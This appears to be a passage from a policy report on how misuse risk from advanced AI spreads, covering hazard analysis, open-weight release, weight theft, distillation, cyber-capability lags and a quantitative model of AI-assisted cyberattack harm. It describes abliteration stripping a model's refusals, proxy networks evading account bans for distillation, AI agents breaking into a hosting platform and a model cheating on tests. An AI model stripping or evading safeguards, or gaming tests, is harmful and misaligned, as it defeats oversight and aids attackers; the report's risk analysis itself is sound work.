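A company that starts its analysis from losses still needs to assess who its opponents are and what they can do before it can decide how strong a barrier has to be. Checking for matching payment cards would catch a careless fraudster, but an intelligence service could easily supply twelve unconnected cards.

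### The same diagram for an open-weight model

If the developer publishes the weights and the fraudster runs the model on his own computer, the developer and most of the links disappear from the diagram.

| Link in the hosted diagram | Type | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting team approves or refuses a customer | Control action | Anyone can download the model |
| Filter blocks a request | Control action | The user decides whether to run a filter |
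| Abuse team suspends an account | Control action | There is no account |
| Regulator orders a change to the service | Control action | An order can affect the developer's next release, but not existing copies |
| Alerts and usage logs reach the abuse team | Feedback | Requests stay on the user's computer |
| Payment details connect several accounts | Feedback | The user pays the developer nothing |
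| Company reports incidents to the regulator | Feedback | The regulator depends on police, banks and the press |

The control diagram shows the lost information as well as the lost barriers, which a bow-tie diagram would also show. The lost information affects controllers who are still in place. For instance, the regulator keeps its legal powers over the developer but no longer learns from it how people use the model.

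The developer retains one important control action, the decision to publish. Publishing could be unsafe if the developer does it before testing the model properly, or before hospitals have had time to strengthen their defences. The developer cannot control how long the release lasts, because taking down its own download page does not end it.

Some of the links return if the fraudster uses an open-weight model on another company's servers. That company has accounts, payment details and possibly logs, so it could take the developer's place in the diagram. But the fraudster can avoid that company by running the model on his own hardware.

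### Evidence that the method finds more

Google has tried STPA on its own services. Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021 on a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), they found defects, and the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done it up front. This is a good result for two people, but the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of online services, which can fail without anyone trying to cause harm. Google continued the work, and in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe using Leveson's model to make its production systems more resilient.

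Most of the evidence for AI products comes from Shalaleh Rismani and co-authors. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees liked that STPA is structured and starts with the people who could suffer a loss. They doubted that their employers had the skills or incentives to use it, and one product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Several also wondered how it would work for a system with no defined application, such as a large language model. These were first impressions, after about a five-minute introduction and ten minutes of discussion.

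A later case study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to a text-to-image model at three stages: preparing the training data, building the model into a product, and an artist's use of the product. STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions at these stages, and failure mode analysis produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes. Both lists have 47 entries and neither was meant to be exhaustive, so the study does not show that STPA finds more problems.

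The comparison suggests that STPA finds different problems from the other method. Both methods found badly set filters. STPA also showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, and that the product team received no feedback from the filter on finished images. The company's vetting team had a similar gap. The comparison is weakened, though, because the same person led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other.

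*From Silos to Systems* extended the work to three systems: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and the use of image generators for storyboards. An audit of the infection-warning model alone could find its accuracy acceptable even if a doctor misunderstood its alarms and made a wrong diagnosis.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering large general-purpose models. It draws on developers' published safety frameworks and other public material to describe a generic developer that uses an AI coding agent internally, then applies STPA and two related methods. One of the related methods, which checks early descriptions of a system for missing controllers and feedback, found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents named no person or team to carry out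 four control actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a system. They gave someone the authority to widen a deployment, but nobody the authority to narrow it. STPA also identified the danger that staff shut down a system only after it has done damage, because a warning is delayed or the decision takes too long.

These findings concern only public documents, and a developer may well have assigned the missing roles internally. The study also examines a company's control of its own AI system, not misuse by customers. A regulator could still ask any developer similar questions about misuse: who can suspend a customer, who can withdraw a model from sale, and how long each takes.

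### Time, probabilities and missing controllers

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA "labor-intensive" and says it is used mainly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. How long it takes depends heavily on the scope. Rismani's text-to-image analyses took 10 to 12 hours per stage, not counting the workshops and interviews that supplied the information. A review of a generative AI training programme took about 50 hours and was "not exhaustive", according to slides from MIT's STPA research group (MIT PSAS, *STPA for Program Management*, 2025). The same group's *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) recommends two to five days of teaching and a facilitator for the first project. It also reports that the US Air Force completed an analysis in one to two weeks before a test flight of an AI-flown aircraft.

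Language models may shorten the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive parts. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate loss scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. They also expect different analysts to draw different diagrams from the same documents. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists.

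In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a finished analysis supplies scenarios but not their likelihoods, so a company with sixty loss scenarios has no ranking of them. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because estimates based on public information would give a false impression of precision. This hardly matters for cheap remedies. The company can let its abuse team see shared payment cards without first calculating how often fraudsters use them. But to choose between doubling the abuse team and rebuilding the filter, it will need estimates, and it can then use the scenarios as branches of an event tree.

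The method's most serious limit for proliferation is that it requires controllers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list systems with no single controller among the cases that their STPA-based framework does not yet fully address. An analyst can still draw the diagram for an open-weight model and mark where a controller is missing, which may help a government decide whether to give cloud providers or download sites new duties. But much of what happens to such a model involves no control, as people copy it, recommend it to friends and build on each other's versions. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback captures this kind of social influence poorly.

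## How advanced AI reaches more people

An analyst can better estimate how far and how quickly a capability will spread by examining each route separately than by using a control diagram, which shows little about people copying a model and passing it on.

| Route | What newcomers get | What it costs them | Who can stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider hosted access | Answers from the model | Usage fees | The developer, or a cloud provider that sells access | Mostly, by closing accounts |
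| Open-weight release | The weights | Computing power to run them | The developer or a regulator, before release | No |
| Theft of weights | The weights | A break-in or a bribe, then computing power | The developer's security staff | Only by catching the thief before the copies spread |
| Distillation | Enough answers to train a similar model | Usage fees and a training run | The developer, if it spots the accounts | No, once the new model exists |
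| Independent replication | An equal capability | Staff, data and a full training run | Governments and chip suppliers, while costs are high | No |

The company's fault tree did not include hosted access, because customers who use it are still subject to the company's safeguards. The table also simplifies what "access" means. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) builds on an earlier study that divided access to models into seven levels.

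### Wider hosted access

A developer keeps control of a hosted model no matter how many customers it gives access to, but it cannot take back answers that users already have, such as letters that a fraudster used the model to write to pensioners.

Developers can also choose their customers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Registration helps only if the registered customer is the real user. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that open fraudulent accounts in bulk and resell access through them. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its customers' requests, which made suspicious ones harder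 to spot. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so closing accounts ends access only for people who cannot easily get another.

### Open-weight release

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. At first only selected security partners could use it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). After two weeks of safety evaluation, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

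The safeguards that remained in the model were weak. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular, in which the published model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights with abliteration, a technique that weakens a model's refusals. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this finding, but Irregular's result is consistent with it.

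After Z.ai released the previous version, GLM-5.2, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This is evidence that criminals are interested in these models, but not that they have caused harm with them.

Running the models is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had several of them attack a simulated company network. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so someone using their own hardware would pay a different amount.

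The openness that rules out a recall also has benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, which could matter a great deal to a hospital with patient records. It can adapt the model to its own work, and the developer cannot change or discontinue the organisation's copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that open release can stimulate innovation, limit market concentration and let outsiders scrutinise models. Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

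Bernardi and colleagues also list harms that open-weight models have already caused, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated images of child abuse. Some propose marginal risk as the standard for release decisions, meaning how much a particular release adds to what people could already do.

### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a trained AI model avoids the cost of training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per roughly 750 words.

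RAND's study listed 38 ways to access a developer's model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, having a spy apply for a job, and armed break-ins. With help from 32 experts, RAND scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, each able to do everything the weaker classes can. It then defined five security levels, one for each class.

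| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest of those powers |

Each defensive measure belongs at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack methods seemed feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a developer needs defences against those eight only from level 4 up. A developer would need level 3 to stop the engineer who copied weights to a drive, because he is an insider. The experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed much more about what states can do.

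According to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, nobody publicly states which level developers have reached, and he or she could only estimate it. Level 5 still seems to be some way off. The first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published only in May 2026, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to achieve it. Nevo, who led the RAND study, also expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. If that happens, a developer's unchanged defences could drop from level 3 to level 2.

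In the known cases, models were leaked rather than stolen in break-ins. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request in 2023, and a week later it was online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked. No theft had been confirmed up to December 2025, but that is only weak evidence of good security. RAND notes that the most capable intruders usually go undiscovered for years, and officials told its researchers that most state operations they knew of had never become public.

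Stealing a model also gains a thief less as open-weight models improve. If an equally capable model will be free to download in six months, stealing today's best released model gives the thief a six-month head start. Stealing an unreleased model could give a considerably longer one.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with another company's hosted model without access to its weights.

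In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to take finished answers and write out the reasoning behind them step by step, which produced large numbers of reasoning examples for training. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to provide feedback for another model learning by trial and error. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

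Anthropic found the campaigns by examining accounts together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, as the fraudster's twelve accounts shared one card, and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic says it has since built tools to detect coordinated activity, tightened its checks on new accounts, and begun sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

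Collecting the answers can be cheap. At a hypothetical price of five cents per exchange, all 16 million would have cost $800,000, though the competitor would still have to train its own model on them. That model will not be an exact copy, and it probably won't have the original's safeguards. Anthropic can close the accounts, but that won't undo any training already done on the answers.

This account comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, which uses it to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) treated the line between theft and standard industry practice as disputed. The counts measure the scale of the campaigns but not how much capability they transferred, so they do not establish Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The three companies Anthropic named do not include Z.ai, which made the strongest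 open-weight models in several of the later cyber tests.

### Independent replication

Other developers can also build an equal capability themselves, and over time this gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. If costs continued to fall at Mosaic's rate, a model that takes $100 million to train today would take $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. (The $100 million is invented, and the rate rests on one vendor's claim about one model.)

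Developers can also improve a model substantially without building a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. In one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can take control of a program, GLM-5.2 failed every task, while GLM-5.3, released about two months later, succeeded in 4 per cent of them. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so any organisation with the skill and computing power could have attempted similar post-training.

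The know-how needed to build advanced AI is harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways techniques could leak, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal some of them. Governments can slow replication by restricting the supply of chips, but only while replication requires many chips. Once a capability is cheap to build, hardly anyone can stop others from building it.

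### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured it in May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

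That figure generously counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations Epoch AI ran on resampled data to account for uncertainty in the scores. Simply requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. Epoch AI also thinks the true gap is probably larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private benchmarks, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show.

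AISI measured only skill at cyberattacks, which is more relevant to misuse. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

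Newer figures do not show the lag still shrinking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index. An earlier study of 291 tasks, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, found a lag of 5.7 months.

In cybersecurity tests, how Chinese models compare with their rivals varies a good deal with the test and the model. On one test of exploiting flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is about four months older, in 56. In November the security company A Security planted flaws in web applications and found that GLM-5.3 and another open-weight model matched or beat five closed ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). None of the five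 came from Anthropic. But in a British and American government assessment, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Some of these scores may also reflect memorisation. In one set of tests, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation doesn't necessarily distort the comparison, but it does make the absolute scores less informative.

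All these measurements predate the latest jump in the capabilities of leading closed models. In early December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated, well-protected company network in every completed run, while an older one had failed every time. The newest model typically needed 15 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. A six-month lag would put this capability in open-weight models by about mid-2027. But AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring.

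### What the lag is worth to defenders

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". While only closed models have a capability, defenders can use those models to find flaws and fix them before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards.

Suppose a new closed model reveals a flaw in many organisations' systems, and that administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. The share still exposed after *t* months is then:

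share exposed = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 3)

The table compares this with administrators who work twice as fast. Both rates are invented.

| Lag | Half patched every three months | Half patched every six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 16% |
| 7 months | 20% | 4% |
| 10 months | 10% | 1% |

At the slower patching rate, a lag of four months instead of seven leaves twice as many systems exposed. Doubling the speed of patching would more than make up for this, since only 16 per cent would remain exposed after four months. The share still exposed depends on the lag divided by the time it takes to patch half the systems, so a government can reduce it by lengthening the lag or speeding up patching. At the slower rate, Z.ai's two-week delay would have given administrators time to patch about a tenth of the vulnerable systems.

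The calculation is optimistic in a few respects. It assumes administrators start patching on the day the closed model comes out. If they need a month to learn of the flaw, a four-month lag leaves half the systems exposed rather than 40 per cent. Some old equipment will never get a patch. Fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

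### Nuclear material and product recalls

Someone can copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. This makes weights harder to track than weapons-grade uranium, though people who want to limit the spread of AI often look to nuclear controls. Inspectors can keep track of uranium because it is scarce, takes large industrial plants to make, and can only be in one place at a time, so taking a kilogram from a store leaves the store a kilogram short.

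The comparison works better for a closed model that has not leaked. Its developer can keep a few copies in known places, and the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. The comparison also works for chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, as ordinary training does. Unlike weights, chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. This control weakens as a given capability requires fewer chips.

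Product recalls work poorly for open-weight AI models. A carmaker can recall a car with faulty brakes because it can usually trace the owner, the owner wants working brakes, and the owner can't copy the car. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has it, and each holder can make more copies. Holders who want to misuse the model, such as fraudsters, also have no wish to give it up, because they want the behavior the developer considers a defect. A request to delete the model would mainly reach people who were not going to misuse it. The developer of a hosted model can do better than a carmaker, since it can replace the model for every user in an afternoon.

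### Restricting models or preparing society

Bernardi and colleagues argue that, as costs fall, more work has to shift from controlling models to preparing society for them. A rule against building or sharing a given capability affects a handful of companies at first, then dozens of organisations, and perhaps one day individuals at home. Enforcing it against all of them would be impractical and require intrusive monitoring. Restrictions also hinder good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but would also hinder medical researchers.

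They call the alternative adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. They compare this to the fall in British pedestrian deaths, which was partly due to speed limits and safety campaigns. They group measures by when they take effect. For the letter fraud, avoidance would mean making the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by keeping lists of pensioners out of criminals' hands. Defence would mean making the letters less likely to succeed, through public warnings and bank holds on unusual transfers. Remedy would mean limiting the damage afterwards, such as by compensating victims.

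A bank's hold on a payment works the same way whether the fraudster used a hosted model, a stolen copy or no AI at all. This is a major advantage when nobody can say how a capability will spread. However, such defences can be slow to adapt. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. He concludes that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

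The measured lags suggest that it is not too late to restrict access, at least to the newest capabilities. A delay of four to seven months is useful if defenders act on it, and there are signs that they do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos Preview appeared, although a disclosed flaw is not yet a patched one. Uren (2026) went a little further than the lags seem to support when he argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos Preview moot. He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

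The two positions overlap. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, and they accept that rules aimed at the most capable models of the day may remain workable after rules aimed at a fixed capability have failed. Defenders of restriction mostly need it to last only until the likely victims are ready. The two sides disagree mainly about how much openness to give up for a few months' delay, and the answer depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and software companies can act.

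It also depends on whether the restriction covers the developers who would end the delay. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models covers certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it has so far covered no open-weight ones.

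## Estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

The value of a few months' delay depends on how much harm attackers would do with a new capability in that time. A test score alone isn't enough to estimate that harm, but in December 2025 SaferAI published a method for converting test scores into estimates of harm in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

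The method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, split each into factors, and estimate those factors for a world without useful AI. They then pick indicators of what AI can do, ask experts how the factors would change as the indicators rise, and combine the answers by simulation. SaferAI wants the result to support statements such as "if a model passes this score, we can be 90 per cent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion".

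### Scenarios and factors

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The SaferAI team took its five classes of attacker, which range from amateurs to the strongest states, from RAND's study of the theft of AI model weights. It grouped targets by how exposed they are and why someone would attack them, so banks and hospitals are in one group and power and water companies are in another. It kept combinations that are realistic, common in the past, likely to change with AI, and different enough from one another. It excluded amateurs attacking a power grid, because they generally lack the skill.

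For each scenario, the team multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

It counts all harm in dollars for simplicity, so a hospital break-in that injures patients enters the total only through its cost.

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

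The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is the chance that an attacker completes a step given that they have completed the one before. The model treats every step as necessary, so an attacker who has completed one step has also completed all the earlier ones.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving from one machine to others, and copying data out. The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. It chose this simpler model because a detailed tree for one particular network would have represented other networks poorly and needed more estimates than experts could supply. However, each step in the model either succeeds or fails, so the model can't represent partial successes, such as a gang stealing half of a hospital's records.

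Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes four attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, then a 0.4 chance of gaining control of the important machines, then a 0.5 chance of locking the files, so its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. If each success does $1 million of damage, the expected yearly harm is 100 × 4 × 0.10 × $1 million = $40 million.

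Now suppose the groups have an AI model that raises the probabilities of the three steps to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.165. The other factors rise too.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 130 | 1.30 | 24% |
| Attempts per actor | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.165 | 1.65 | 46% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.10 | 9% |
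| Yearly harm | $40 million | about $118 million | 2.95 | 100% |

The last column shows each factor's share of the rise in harm. If only one factor changed at a time, the four would add $12 million, $10 million, $26 million and $4 million, a total of $52 million. The harm actually rises by $78 million, because the extra groups also make more attempts and more of those attempts succeed. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of the whole rise can be calculated as the logarithm of its own ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. For the probability of success, this is ln 1.65 ÷ ln 2.95 = 0.50 ÷ 1.08, or 46 per cent.

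Murray and colleagues derive the same rule from Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The shares can help in choosing where to act. In the example, almost half the rise comes from attacks succeeding more often, so better defences at small firms would address more of the rise than arrests that brought the number of groups back to 100.

### The baseline and the indicators

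The team took its baseline figures from police and government agencies, security companies, the press and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before attackers adopted AI widely. An expert reviewed each baseline model. The data are poor because attackers publish little, and mainly about their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they notice and may not report those.

Failed attempts are therefore the hardest to count. In the example, 360 of the 400 attempts fail. If half of those left no record, an analyst would see 40 successes in 220 attempts and estimate the probability of success at 0.18 instead of 0.10. The baseline harm would still be $40 million, since the number of successes is the same, but the analyst would underestimate how much AI could raise the success rate.

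The next step requires key risk indicators, which are quantities that can be measured regularly and that change with the risk. The team reviewed two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to grade the answers. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and the fastest human team's time gives a rough measure of each puzzle's difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them, and the AI model has to detect, exploit or repair each flaw.

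The risk models score an AI system by the hardest task it can solve. This is a simplification, because a system may solve a hard task and fail an easier one. A larger weakness is that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so an expert estimating how AI improves a phishing email had to reason from an AI system's skill at breaking into software.

### Asking human and simulated experts

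The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each of five levels of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. In a variant of the Delphi method, they first made estimates alone, then explained their reasons in an online discussion led by superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction), and then revised their estimates.

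One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process took weeks or months. The nine experts therefore covered only ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asking it to make estimates in each role. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

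### Combining the estimates

The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, which can be drawn as boxes joined by arrows that run from the benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the total harm. Each factor has a range of possible values, with a probability for each. The range shifts when a score changes, so an analyst can enter a harder Cybench task and see how the estimated harm changes.

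To fill the boxes, the team fits a curve to each expert's answers and treats the best guess as the most likely value. For quantities such as the number of actors, the mean of the curve is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is 130 actors, and the fitted curve runs from 100 to 400. The mean is (100 + 4 × 130 + 400) ÷ 6 = 170, which is higher than the best guess because the expert's range extends much further above 130 than below it.

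Monte Carlo sampling then combines the curves. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. If 5 per cent of the results exceed $200 million, the estimated probability that expected yearly harm exceeds $200 million is 5 per cent.

Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time keeps that expert's views together. For example, an optimist might expect 110 actors and a success rate of 0.12, while a pessimist expects 150 and 0.21. With five attempts per actor and $1.1 million of damage per success, their totals are about $73 million and $173 million. If the computer picked an expert at random for each factor, about half its results would combine one expert's number of actors with the other's success rate, which neither expert believes. The average would fall from $123 million to $118 million, and the results would vary less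 than the experts' own estimates.

The output describes uncertainty about an average, so, unlike Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, it doesn't distinguish a steady stream of small attacks from one enormous attack every few decades. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find rare extremes hard to judge and that modeling those extremes separately would probably be more accurate.

### What the nine models show

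The table gives the nine scenarios and compares the estimated harm with the best AI of late 2025 to the harm without AI.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then a changed invoice | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Firms and clinics with sensitive data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion | Higher |
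| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to steal and resell passwords | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Banks, shops, telecoms firms | Flooding servers with traffic | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading cyber power | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading cyber power | Major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
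| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons contractor | Theft of designs | Lower |

Estimated harm rose the most for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts' rationale was that existing AI models could already help write personalized emails and collect information about the recipients. Otherwise, the results showed no clear link between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. Estimated harm was considerably higher again for a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks.

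No factor dominated across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor. The simulated experts thought that attackers would risk arrest more if they struck more often, or would lack the infrastructure to do so. The team had included two attacks with both small and large victims to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims. The ransomware results showed no clear sign of this. AI drew more attackers towards large electricity companies, but successful attacks on them rose less than on small ones.

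Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider comparisons more useful, for example when deciding which risks to work on first.

Even comparisons depend on the simulated experts' estimates, which the team could check against those of the nine human experts only for ransomware attacks on small firms. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors or the damage were sometimes up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

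Moderate differences become so large because the formula multiplies its factors. Three of the four are quantities, so an expert who puts each of them at half of a colleague's value gets an eighth of the colleague's total. The simulated experts also sometimes made the logical error of predicting less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, although they had been told in the instructions that it could solve all the easier ones too.

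The human experts' estimates also had flaws. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. There is no measured outcome to show which group was closer to the truth. A cautious company would give more weight to the human estimates, but these came from only nine volunteers and covered only one of the nine scenarios.

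### The espionage estimate and a real campaign

The espionage estimate is the strangest of the nine because, with the AI of late 2025, all four factors came out below the baseline. In this scenario, a top state unit steals missile or aircraft designs with malware that rewrites parts of itself to escape detection.

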